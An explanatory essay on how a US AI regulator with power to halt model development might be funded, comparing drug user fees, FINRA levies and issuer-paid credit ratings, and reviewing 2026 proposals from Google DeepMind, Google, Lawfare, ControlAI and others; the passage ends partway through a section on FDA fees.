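# How an AI regulator with the power to halt development should be funded: lessons from drug user fees and issuer-paid credit ratings

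## Who pays for regulators, and how money can sway them

A regulator gets its money from taxpayers, the companies it supervises, or both. Scholars have long disagreed about how much the source matters. Some argue that an agency funded by industry fees will be lenient with the industry. Others doubt that an agency is any more independent when its budget depends on a legislature's annual vote.

The dispute now matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because American proposals of 2026 would give public bodies some power to block dangerous models. Here, "halt authority" means a body with legal power to stop the training, internal use or release of AI models. Such a body needs staff who can test the models, computers to run the tests, and lawyers to defend it when companies sue. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues surveyed auditing in nine high-risk settings, including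 aircraft certification and nuclear cybersecurity. They roughly estimated that a public body auditing advanced AI might need hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union. Someone has to pay the staff every year, even after they have stopped a large company's most valuable project.

### Four ways to pay

An appropriation is money a legislature grants to an agency, usually for one year, much as a town council approves a police budget each spring.

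A user fee is a charge a regulated firm pays its regulator for a service, such as reviewing an application. A pesticide maker, for example, pays one when it asks the US Environmental Protection Agency to review a new product. The Congressional Research Service's *Economics of Federal User Fees* uses the everyday example of a national park entrance charge to distinguish fees from taxes. Nobody has to visit the park, whereas the government can compel people to pay a tax.

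A levy is a compulsory charge on an industry to fund its regulator, and a firm owes it whether or not it asks for anything. In the same way, the owner of a ground-floor flat pays towards the building's lift through the service charge. American officials tend to group levies with user fees. *Federal User Fees* (2015), a study by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), calls both "regulatory user fees", but its examples show the difference. Banks pay their federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, twice a year, and the amount depends partly on their assets but not on how many hours examiners spend on them. Tobacco manufacturers and importers fund the entire budget of the federal center that regulates tobacco, including its work teaching the public about the dangers of their products.

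Under issuer-pays, the party being judged chooses and pays the judge. The name comes from the bond market, where companies that issue bonds pay rating agencies to grade them. A landlord is in the same position when he rings round for an electrician to sign a safety certificate for the wiring.

A regulator can depend on industry for its income and still need politicians' permission to spend it. As GAO explains, an agency needs one legal authority to charge a fee and another to use the proceeds, and Congress often grants the first while keeping some control over the second. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, is funded by transaction fees in an accounting sense, but Congress decides each year how much it may spend, and the SEC then sets the fee rate to match. Congress's budget rules, set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional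 Rules and Practices Concerning User Fees and Other Nonrevenue Collections*, describe this kind of charge, which falls on the regulated class and not on the general public, supports only the activity in question, and remains subject to annual appropriation.

### Capture, bias and speed

Most worries about industry money are about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates rather than the public's. People use the term loosely, so Carpenter and Moss (2014) proposed a stricter definition in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. On their definition, regulation is captured only if it repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and only if the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Anyone alleging capture should therefore define the public interest specifically enough to be proved wrong, show that policy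 moved away from it, and show that the industry's efforts plausibly caused a good part of the move. The public interest is the hardest of these to establish. In the online publication ProMarket, Carpenter suggested that one way to identify it is from the statutes Congress has passed.

Much of the familiar evidence does not meet this standard. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising against seeking repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national regulator of railroads. Olney argued that such a commission would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one observer with a stake in the matter predicted capture.

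They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the good that regulation does, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rules were abolished or the agency replaced. Evidence that industry money would somewhat soften the decisions of a regulator with the power to halt AI development is therefore not enough reason to go without one.

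New money can also change an agency's output regardless of who supplies it. Suppose a drug reviewer takes twenty months to reach a sound approval, and with more colleagues reaches the same approval in ten. The company gains, but the decision isn't biased, because a biased decision is one in which the same evidence gets a different verdict because of the money. A better-staffed agency may also change its verdicts to the payers' disadvantage, by catching faults that overworked reviewers used to miss.

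Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have often confused speed with leniency. After the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 (PDUFA) let the FDA charge drug companies for reviews, approvals came faster, and some critics took the speed itself as a sign of industry influence. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 new drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000. Review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional staff, and the amount of money for staff mattered far more than its source. This is good evidence about speed but little evidence about leniency, which one can judge only by looking at which drugs the FDA approved and how they turned out.

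A lack of money can also make an agency lenient. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared state and federal examiners of American banks and found that the state examiners were consistently more lenient. This was partly because they were concerned for the local economy and partly because the more lenient states lacked money and trained staff. The study found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the hope of a later job at a bank. If shortages cause leniency, then industry money that ends a shortage could make a regulator stricter.

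### Five channels

Funding could influence a regulator's decisions through at least five channels. Each would show up in a different place, so a finding about one is weak evidence about the others.

*The payer can take its business elsewhere.* This is the danger in having issuers pay for their own ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied it in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state. An auditor who reported too many violations risked losing clients. If that risk affects judgments, auditors whom clients can dismiss should be more lenient than those whom clients cannot, and doubtful cases should cluster just on the passing side of the line. Both were true in Gujarat, where auditors reported many readings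 slightly below the legal limit when the true figure was usually higher. An audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them. An agency with sole jurisdiction is much safer from this danger, but not entirely safe if firms can move. American banks can switch between state and national charters, and Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' choices of which state to enter were correlated with how lenient the state's examiners were.

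*The payer bargains over renewal.* Some fee laws expire unless the legislature renews them, and the payers take part in the negotiations. PDUFA must be renewed every five years, and each renewal comes with performance goals that the FDA negotiates, such as target times for reviews. If payers gain influence this way, one would expect general terms (deadlines, meeting rights, standards of evidence) to change around renewal dates in ways that match what industry asked for. One would not expect large payers to win more favorable verdicts than small ones. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Worst of Both Worlds*, an essay critical of the FDA's funding, points to the 2012 renewal, in which manufacturers negotiated for the agency to consider data from outside the usual controlled trials. The timing fits, although others may have supported the change for scientific reasons.

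*Income depends on the number of applications or approvals.* An agency has a reason to attract applications if applicants pay whatever the outcome, and a reason to approve them if the fee is due only on approval. The US patent office shows how strong the second incentive can be. In 2011, according to Frakes and Wasserman's *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?* (2013), examining an application cost the office about $3,600 on average. A large company paid $1,090 for the examination, so the office lost roughly $2,500 if it refused the patent. If it granted the patent, the company paid another $1,510, plus $7,570 in three instalments if it kept the patent in force for the full term. The office spent very little on patents after issuing them, and the fees it collected for granted patents made up more than half of its patent budget.

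Approvals should then rise most for the applications that bring in the most money, and Frakes and Wasserman found that they did after Congress moved the office almost wholly onto fees in 1991. The office favoured large companies, which pay twice what small ones do, and technologies whose owners tend to keep renewing their patents. It did so mainly when it was short of money, which they read as a sign that officials were trying to keep an underfunded office running rather than expand it. No applicant had to lobby for this. By Carpenter and Moss's definition it would not count as capture, because the industry didn't intend it, but the public still gets the undeserved patents.

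A regulator is easier to sway when one payer supplies a large share of its income. An agency with five large payers has more to lose by offending one of them than an agency with ten thousand small payers. If this were influencing decisions, the agency would treat bigger payers more leniently on equal evidence, and the leniency would grow with the payer's share of the budget. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, that graded the same companies. The gap between their ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Any test for such leniency has to compare cases with equal evidence, because big firms can also afford better lawyers and more thorough applications, and may deserve some of their success.

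*The legislature cuts the budget.* An agency that runs on public money depends on the legislature for it. If the threat of a cut works, we would expect the agency to open fewer cases against firms with powerful friends in the legislature, or to be less active in the months before a budget vote. We would also expect enforcement to drop after a cut even though firms behave no better. Fees do not remove the threat if the legislature still decides what the agency may spend. In fiscal year 2002, the patent office could not spend $304.1 million of the fees it had collected, according to Frakes and Wasserman. GAO reported that by the end of fiscal year 2014 the SEC had built up $6.6 billion in fees that it could not spend without a further act of Congress. The FDA stops collecting user fees during government shutdowns, although industry supplies nearly half of its budget, according to the Petrie-Flom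 Center essay.

### What counts as evidence

Comparing industry-funded regulators with others, or one regulator before and after fees began, doesn't prove much about whether industry money makes regulators more lenient. Fees tend to arrive together with new staff, new deadlines and new laws, and any of these could account for what follows. Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA ''has no impact on approval times''* (2003), a trade-press report on the study by Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, notes that the number of FDA drug reviewers had already been growing rapidly for about five years, on federal money, before PDUFA introduced fees in 1992. Comparing approval times before and after 1992 would therefore attribute some of the effect of the earlier hiring to the fees.

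Firms also choose their regulators where they can, so if state-chartered banks get better marks from their examiners, that could mean either that the examiners are lenient or that sound banks prefer state charters. Looking for who gained from a decision does not show whether the regulator was swayed either. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who argued that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is virtually certain to succeed.

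Better evidence comes from cases where the payer changes but the task stays the same. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) examines one from the 1970s. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors until July 1974 and then began charging issuers too. The two agencies graded many of the same bonds, so S&P's grades can be compared with Moody's. S&P's grades were lower than Moody's before the switch, then rose by about a fifth of a rating category, closing the gap. A general change in the economy or in bond quality would have affected both agencies' grades. The rise also appeared only where the conflict of interest was greater, on bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a good grade. The comparison cannot settle which agency's grades were right, since Moody's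 charged issuers throughout.

No comparable office stayed taxpayer-funded after 1991, so Frakes and Wasserman compared types of patent application. They tested whether grants rose more after the change for the types that brought the patent office more money. This is a reasonable substitute for a comparison office, but it makes it harder to rule out the effect of some other event in the early 1990s that favored large firms.

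A fixed rotation can stop firms from choosing which regulator examines them. Under rules dating from 1994, state and federal examiners alternate at many state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months, and the banks have no say in the order. This let Agarwal and colleagues compare the ratings that the same bank received from each type of examiner. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. This is convincing evidence that two agencies can apply identical rules differently, but it does not isolate the effect of funding, because state and federal agencies differ in many other ways.

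The Gujarat study provides stronger evidence still, because it used random assignment. Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator and 473 plants, half of which were chosen at random to come under new rules. Those plants had to use an auditor whom the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, independent inspectors repeated a sample of the measurements unannounced, and in the second year accuracy affected the auditor's pay. False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they too reported more honestly under the new one, so the result does not come from hiring better people. The repeat measurements also provided an independent check on the auditors' accuracy, which the bond study lacked. But because all the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement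 came from taking payment out of the plants' hands and how much from the fear of inspection.

Legislatures are unlikely to choose at random which agencies are funded by fees, so evidence about government regulators has to come mostly from changes in the law. A study of such a change is most useful when it has a comparison group that the new law didn't affect and an independent measure of whether the regulator's decisions were right. The evidence is stronger still if decisions shifted most where the most money was at stake.

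## Three views on who should pay for an AI regulator

Congress has not yet created an AI regulator with the power to halt development, so nobody can compare one that developers fund with one that taxpayers fund. The people designing such a body argue from precedents in other industries. Those who want developers to pay point to stockbrokers, and sometimes to drug companies, which help fund their regulators. Those who don't want developers' money to fund safety standards point to the credit rating agencies of 2008. Others would make the industry pay but stop companies from choosing their own examiners, and they cite Enron's auditor as a warning.

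Most of the proposals date from the summer of 2026, just after the government had halted an AI product without a regulator in place. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established procedure to follow. Its competitor OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to release its next model only to partners the government had vetted.

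### Developers should pay

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposed something more permanent. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for an American standards body to test the most capable ("frontier") models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

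Hassabis wrote that the funding should be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry", because the body would need to attract first-rate engineers and pay for enough computing power to run large tests. He told Axios that independent members would hold a majority on its board, and he hoped to see it running before the end of the year. The essay leaves open what the charge would be based on, who would set it, and whether companies would keep paying in full during a slowdown.

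Hassabis modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, an industry-funded private body that writes and enforces binding rules for that industry under a government agency's supervision. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI* (Fortune, 2026) listed the chief executives of Microsoft and Block among the proposal's supporters and suggested that the White House would like that taxpayers wouldn't have to pay. The administration was already considering a similar body, although *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that it was unclear how the government would fund it. In September OpenAI said that it was working with its two rivals on a standards body, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards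 body* (2026). However, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier called for a public agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block unsafe models.

A few weeks before Hassabis published his proposal, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposed a "frontier AI regulatory organization" that the industry would fund and a federal agency could overrule. The organization could pay market salaries, and its board would mix independent directors with industry representatives. Before releasing a significantly new model, developers would attest that they had followed their own published safety frameworks. They could also hire outside auditors once a year to check that they had done so. A company could correct problems before its auditor finished the report, which would then go to the organization in confidence. Kent Walker of Google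 (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, described the audits as voluntary. Under Google's plan, developers would jointly fund the organization, but each would choose and pay its own auditor, as bond issuers do with rating agencies.

The most detailed argument for industry funding comes from Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who wrote two articles for the online publication Lawfare. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026), published in April, starts with competition between developers. A developer that spends longer on safety tests releases its models later, loses customers, and may lose the investors it needs for the next model. If the law made every developer join one body and obey its rules, no developer would fall behind its competitors by being careful.

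In July, Thomas (2026) gave three further reasons for relying on the industry's money in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. First, a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and Congress does not write laws that let civil servants earn that much. At that rate, 300 engineers would cost $300 million a year, before any spending on computing. Second, Thomas considers congressional appropriations too unstable to rely on. Third, as Thomas reads *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so an agency's formal independence no longer protects it from politics. The president cannot dismiss the board of a private nonprofit.

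Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give a public agency most of the same advantages by letting it hire outside the civil service pay scale, funding it from charges on industry, and putting industry experts on its technical committees. But he argues that Congress has never given a direct regulator all of these features, though it has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory organizations in finance and energy.

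Thomas argues that every kind of regulation risks capture, including the present system, in which technology companies lobby largely out of public view. He also expects members to want the rules enforced, because each would like to see its rivals scrutinized. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, and each new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. He wants the second rule so that the industry respects the people it answers to, but it would also let the industry's governors veto any independent candidate. A government agency would supervise the body, approve its budget and rules, write rules itself if the body failed to, and punish the body for not enforcing them.

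The two articles differ on who would stop a dangerous model. In April, Thomas would have let the industry body suspend it. In July, he expected the body to handle lighter sanctions, such as extra tests for a borderline model, and the supervising agency to save its resources for violations serious enough to warrant suspending a released model. He does not say how the supervising agency would get its own money.

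Some people who favor much stricter regulation also want developers to pay. ControlAI is a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligent AI. Its policy brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, calls for a public agency that would license developers. A company would need a license to train any model using more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Large data centers and anyone building an application on a licensed model would also need their own licenses. The agency would forbid AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, and an expert board could order a company to shut down a dangerous model.

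ControlAI suggests funding this agency with fees from the companies it regulates, "to align incentives and to ensure prompt regulatory action". It cites what it calls the FDA's "proven approach to industry partnership" and links to the FDA's page on generic-drug fees, which are separate from the PDUFA fees on new drugs. The brief doesn't spell out the reasoning, but presumably a company that cannot train a model without a license wants its application read quickly and will pay for the staff to read it. A strict regulator could then be thorough without making companies wait for years.

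### How FINRA gets its money

FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and more than 630,000 registered brokers and other staff. A brokerage firm has to belong to FINRA to trade securities, so it cannot switch to a more lenient regulator.

FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) puts its 2025 operating revenue at $1,663 million. Levies on member firms supplied 60 percent. A firm pays one annual charge based on its previous year's revenue, another based on its number of registered representatives, and a monthly charge on its trading. Another 23 percent came from user fees for services such as registering brokers, running their qualifying exams and reviewing advertisements. The remaining 17 percent came mostly from contract work, such as watching for misconduct on stock exchanges.

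FINRA can raise this money without a vote in Congress. Its board approves any new or changed fee and files it with the SEC, which publishes it for public comment. FINRA also has savings, originally from the sale of the Nasdaq stock exchange, and its board tries to keep at least a year's spending in reserve. An agency funded by annual appropriations has no such reserve.

Because the levies follow the industry's revenue and trading, FINRA's income rises when business is good. In 2024 and 2025 it rose more than FINRA expected, and the board returned $150 million to member firms. FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) also shows planned operating expenses about 10 percent below the 2025 budget, partly because FINRA paid some staff to leave voluntarily. FINRA presents the cuts as efficiency and the refunds as what a nonprofit should do with a surplus. Industry members hold ten of the 22 seats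 on the board that made those decisions.

Public governors hold 11 of the other seats, and the chief executive holds the last. FINRA's *Composition and Qualifications of the Board*, part of its by-laws, requires public governors to outnumber industry governors. The public governors have a majority of one over the industry governors but make up only half of the board. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, and the board appoints everyone else, including the public governors, from its nominating committee's list. A public governor may have no "material business relationship" with a broker. Current public governors include former regulators, the general counsel of a Texas pension fund, and a former chief financial officer of the investment bank Piper Sandler.

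### What FINRA's critics say

Many of the complaints are about who counts as "public". *FINRA Governance Review* (Stoltmann and Edwards) examined the governors in about 2017 for an association of lawyers who represent investors in disputes with brokers. It found that public governors had often spent long careers at large Wall Street firms. The chairman at the time had first joined the board of FINRA's predecessor as an industry governor. That body later reclassified him as "non-industry" and then as "public", although he worked for the same insurance company throughout.

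The predecessor had already failed badly once. In the 1990s, academics found that dealers were colluding to keep a wide gap between the prices at which they bought and sold shares. The predecessor had known the facts for some time and had done nothing to protect investors. It then agreed to a board with most members from outside the industry.

The SEC is supposed to catch such problems, but Stoltmann and Edwards quote a 2012 GAO finding that it had done little or nothing to check FINRA's governance. The SEC has since become more active. GAO's *SEC’s Oversight of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024) counted 21 SEC inspections of FINRA's programs begun in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, some covering conflicts of interest and the transparency of FINRA's governance.

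Others argue that FINRA is too gentle with its members. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who said that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply fully with the rules. A consulting firm that works with securities lawyers identified at least 13 brokerages that it thought deserved FINRA's new "restricted" label for high-risk firms, but FINRA gave the label to none in the first year. Financial Advisor's *Critics Slam Finra's Industry Tilt At House Hearing* (2026) reports on a March 2026 hearing where the chairman said that funding a regulator through its members' fees raised legitimate questions about incentives. An investors' advocate told the same hearing that 37 cents of every dollar FINRA's arbitrators awarded to investors in 2024 went unpaid. Britton's *House Subcommittee Considers Bill to Fold FINRA into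 SEC* (2026) reports that the committee was considering a bill to move FINRA's work into the SEC.

These complaints may be fair, but they are weak evidence about the effect of funding. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) reports that FINRA's disciplinary actions rose sharply in the years after the 2008 financial crisis and have fallen steadily over the past decade, including a 22 percent drop in 2025, to 431. The industry funded FINRA throughout, so its money alone cannot explain both the rise and the fall. Besides, brokers also sit on FINRA's board. When the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) opposed a similar body for investment advisers, it argued that an organization may be easier to capture if the industry supplies both the money and some of the governors.

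FINRA also keeps the fines it collects, which gives it a financial reason to punish firms too much. InvestmentNews' *Warning*, an older commentary, complained that FINRA "eats what it kills", whereas the SEC passes its fines on to the Treasury or to victims. The sums are small next to FINRA's budget, with a total of $74.2 million given in its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. FINRA now budgets as if it will collect no fines, ignores them when setting pay, and requires separate approval to spend them.

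Peirce criticized FINRA from the opposite direction, arguing in *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* that it is no longer really self-regulatory because it exercises a great deal of government power over its members without being properly accountable. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) went further in its response to the proposals for an AI version, arguing that FINRA is unconstitutional.

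The constitutional problem matters most for the power to halt development, as a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute explains. Congress generally cannot give coercive power to a private body unless public officials keep the final decision. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the case. Blocking an AI company's main model could hurt it as much as expulsion hurts a broker. An industry-funded body might therefore be able to test a model and recommend a halt, but a public agency, which would also need funding, would probably have to approve the order.

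FINRA's defenders think it is fair that brokers, not taxpayers, pay for the oversight of brokers. At the March hearing, the law professor Onnig Dombalagian counted this among the basic principles of self-regulation, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA remains under pressure*. The same reasoning would apply to AI companies, but there are far fewer of them. The average FINRA member pays about 0.03 percent of the members' total, though the largest firms pay much more. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, which would make the average share about 8 percent. He acknowledges that a small membership concentrates power, but thinks the public and the supervising agency would find a dozen companies much easier to watch than thousands of brokers.

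### Keep developers' money away from the standards

Nine days after Hassabis's essay appeared, the specialists Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy replied in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Vinh Nguyen had been chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi had been chief AI advisor at the federal standards institute. The three accepted that a body like FINRA could work, but their main worry was how it would be funded. They wrote that the closest comparison to AI companies funding their own evaluators was the issuer-pays model of credit ratings, which lost the public's trust in the 2008 crisis.

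Nguyen and colleagues doubt that putting independent people on the board solves the problem. FINRA relies on public governors to outnumber industry ones, but Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the public members' outside interests change over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities. This can happen even while the board meets its quota of public members. Stoltmann and Edwards's account of the reclassified chairman is an example of a board member being labelled public when their independence is doubtful.

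Nguyen and colleagues would instead divide the work into three parts and fund each separately. The first is writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested". Only neutral money from outside the industry should pay for that, and "no dollar generated by an AI company" should influence it. The second is building shared tools for evaluators. AI companies could pay for these through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which develops common AI benchmarks. The third is evaluating the models, which they would give to institutions with a record of working in the public interest. Their example pairs RAND, a research organization with long experience of classified work, with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group.

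It makes sense to be strictest about the specifications, because a flaw there affects every evaluation. Suppose the specification counts a model as safe if it refuses nine out of ten requests for help with a cyberattack. Even an evaluator with no ties to the industry would have to pass a model that helps with the tenth, so a company that could influence the specification would not need to influence the evaluator. Shared testing tools are less dangerous because every company has to use the same ones and outsiders can check whether they work.

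Under the proposal, the regulator would still depend partly on industry money. Nguyen and colleagues say that companies could fund and staff most of what is missing, and they want multiyear financial commitments from the leading developers. Any agreement would tie the money to access to the companies' models, including those used only internally, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. At present, evaluators see a model only if its developer agrees, usually under a confidentiality agreement and one release at a time. A company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can deny that evaluator access to the next model, whoever funds it.

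They also want to make evaluation a career in its own right, with rules on conflicts of interest and scholarships for people who commit to working in the field. Otherwise evaluators may treat the work as a step towards a job at a company they evaluate.

They also argue that officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to accept safety certificates from an American body that American companies pay for. If the certificates are meant to help those companies sell their models abroad, it is in the companies' own interest not to fund the standards.

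Nguyen and colleagues do not say where the neutral money would come from. The obvious sources are taxpayers and charitable foundations. Thomas considers congressional money unstable, and supporters of a pooled industry fund consider charitable money unpredictable and too small.

### The industry pays but doesn't choose

Two European researchers, Koivula and Tlaie (2025), had proposed such a fund a year earlier in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press. Leading companies would pay a fixed share of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, for instance 0.05 percent, into an AI Assessment Fund. By their figures, that came to between $10 million and $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay their financial auditors. The fund, not the companies, would choose and pay each assessor.

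Their cautionary example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. Many of the organizations that assess AI models are small, so losing one large client could hurt them badly. Koivula and Tlaie also point to less direct ties. An assessor who used to work at an AI company may still own shares in it, and one who hopes to work there next may not want to offend it.

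They are more hopeful about inspection that an industry pays for jointly. After a boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect boilers. It was the beginning of the TÜV organizations, which now inspect products ranging from cars to medical devices. The businessmen paid for the inspectors but also needed them, because any of their own boilers could have been the next to explode.

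An independent nonprofit would run the fund. It would set minimum qualifications for assessors, approve their methods, and move them to a different company after a fixed period so that none became too attached to one developer. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face penalties. Industry would still have some influence. Its representatives would advise the nonprofit, and Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' own association, provide the initial funding. They do not propose a law requiring companies to contribute.

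Thomas's levy would be compulsory. In April he wanted developers to pay fees to the self-regulatory organization. By July he had decided to charge the companies that supply computing power instead, expecting them to pass the cost on to their customers. Everyone who uses AI on American computers would then contribute, including people who use foreign models or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. No single developer would supply enough of the money to threaten the regulator by withholding it.

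The law would set a minimum and a maximum for the levy, as a percentage of spending on computing. Thomas gives no figures, but if the limits were 0.1 and 0.3 percent and customers spent $200 billion a year, the levy would have to raise between $200 million and $600 million. The body would set its own budget within those limits, subject to the supervising agency's approval. The minimum would stop a hostile legislature or industry from underfunding the body, and the maximum would limit what customers pay if it keeps growing. If the law had no expiry date, the companies would also lack the regular chance to bargain over its terms that drug companies get at each renewal of PDUFA.

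Thomas's levy weakens the link between the payer and the regulated company but does not break it, because some large suppliers of computing power, including Google, also develop frontier models. The industry would also elect some of the governors who write the rules, so companies would lose control over the money but keep some control over what it pays for. His design therefore gives the industry more control than the AI Assessment Fund does, in which industry representatives only advise.

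### Four questions of fact

The dispute is partly about whether it is fair for taxpayers to pay to oversee a profitable industry, which evidence cannot settle. But each proposal also depends on predictions about how regulators behave.

The case for charging developers fees depends on whether fees change a regulator's verdicts or only how fast it reaches them. ControlAI expects a strict regulator funded by fees to make prompt decisions. If ControlAI is right, industry money only pays for more staff, and developers might as well provide it. The comparison with credit ratings holds only if the money also affects the verdicts. The FDA's record under PDUFA is the best place to look for evidence of that effect.

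Even if money biases verdicts, the harm could come from the payment itself or from the payer's freedom to choose who judges it. Bond issuers before 2008 both paid the rating agencies and chose them, so their case alone cannot show which caused the harm. If the cause is choice, a levy or a pooled fund would remove most of the harm, and Google's plan to let developers hire their own auditors would be the weakest part of its proposal. But if payment alone can bias verdicts, a compulsory levy would still leave a problem, and the case for neutral money would be much stronger. The Gujarat experiment does not settle the question either, because it changed several things at once.

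Public money would not necessarily be safer. Thomas's argument depends on Congress and the president threatening a regulator's independence at least as much as the industry does. Nguyen and colleagues' argument depends on finding a source of money that avoids both threats. Deciding between them requires knowing how often legislatures use budgets to punish regulators, and whether agencies with their own income are any bolder.

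Last, the power to halt development may change who should pay, because existing bodies rarely stop the firms that fund them. In 2025, FINRA expelled one of its about 3,200 firms and suspended four, so its income hardly depended on any of those decisions. An AI regulator funded by a dozen companies could lose a noticeable part of its budget by stopping one of them, if its fees depended on the activity it stopped. A slowdown of the kind Hassabis describes would affect all the leading developers at once.

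## How drug companies' fees work at the FDA

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to show the FDA that the drug is safe and effective. Since Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) in 1992, the company has also had to pay fees that help pay the staff who review that evidence.

### Why Congress allowed the fees

Before PDUFA, companies often waited more than two years for a decision. At the FDA's *Public Meeting on Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), Marty Makary, the agency's commissioner at the time, repeated stories he had heard about companies that didn't trust the mail and delivered boxes of paper to an FDA warehouse by hand. At the back of the warehouse, they could see applications they had dropped off up to a year earlier. Andrew Kish, who directs the FDA office that analyzes the fee program, said at the same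 meeting that "we just didn't have the staff to do the work".

The AIDS epidemic made the delays much harder to defend. Patients had few treatments, and activists demanded that the FDA review new ones as fast as possible. According to PhRMA, the trade association of the large drug companies, more than 70 percent of new medicines at that time were approved in another country first.

PDUFA let the FDA charge drug companies to help pay for extra reviewers, rather than having taxpayers pay for all of them. In return, the FDA agreed to meet targets for how quickly it reviewed drugs.

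Drug companies' fees paid for 7 percent of the FDA's drug-review program in 1993 and 78 percent in 2024, according to the agency's slides from its July 2025 meeting, *Public Meeting on the Reauthorization of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act* (2025). Over the same period, the program's yearly spending grew from $135 million to about $1.8 billion. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* puts the industry's share at 77 percent in fiscal year 2025, or $1.36 billion out of $1.76 billion. Together with taxpayers' money, the fees paid for the equivalent of 5,153 full-time staff.

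Industry pays a smaller share of the FDA's total budget, nearly half. That share includes separate fees from makers of generic drugs, medical devices and tobacco products. Taxpayers gave the agency $3.5 billion for salaries and expenses in 2025, not counting rent, and that money also has to cover its work on food and much else. If the prescription drug fees stopped, drug review would lose three quarters of its funding, while food inspectors would keep their jobs.

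### What a company pays

A company pays an application fee when it asks the FDA to approve a drug. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists the fee as $4,600,753 if the application needs clinical data on safety or effectiveness, and half that if it doesn't.

The fee is due when the company submits its application. If the FDA reviews the drug and rejects it, the company gets no refund but can resubmit the application without paying again. Unlike at the patent office, a rejection therefore doesn't reduce the agency's fee income. A rejection does create some unpaid work if the company resubmits, because reviewers have to go through the application again. If the FDA refuses to accept an application for review, it returns 75 percent of the fee.

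The other charge is an annual program fee, which is closer to a levy than a user fee. Companies pay $416,857 for each approved prescription drug. The FDA counts each strength of a drug separately, up to five fees per approval. A company owes no fee for a drug once the FDA lists an equivalent product, such as a generic copy.

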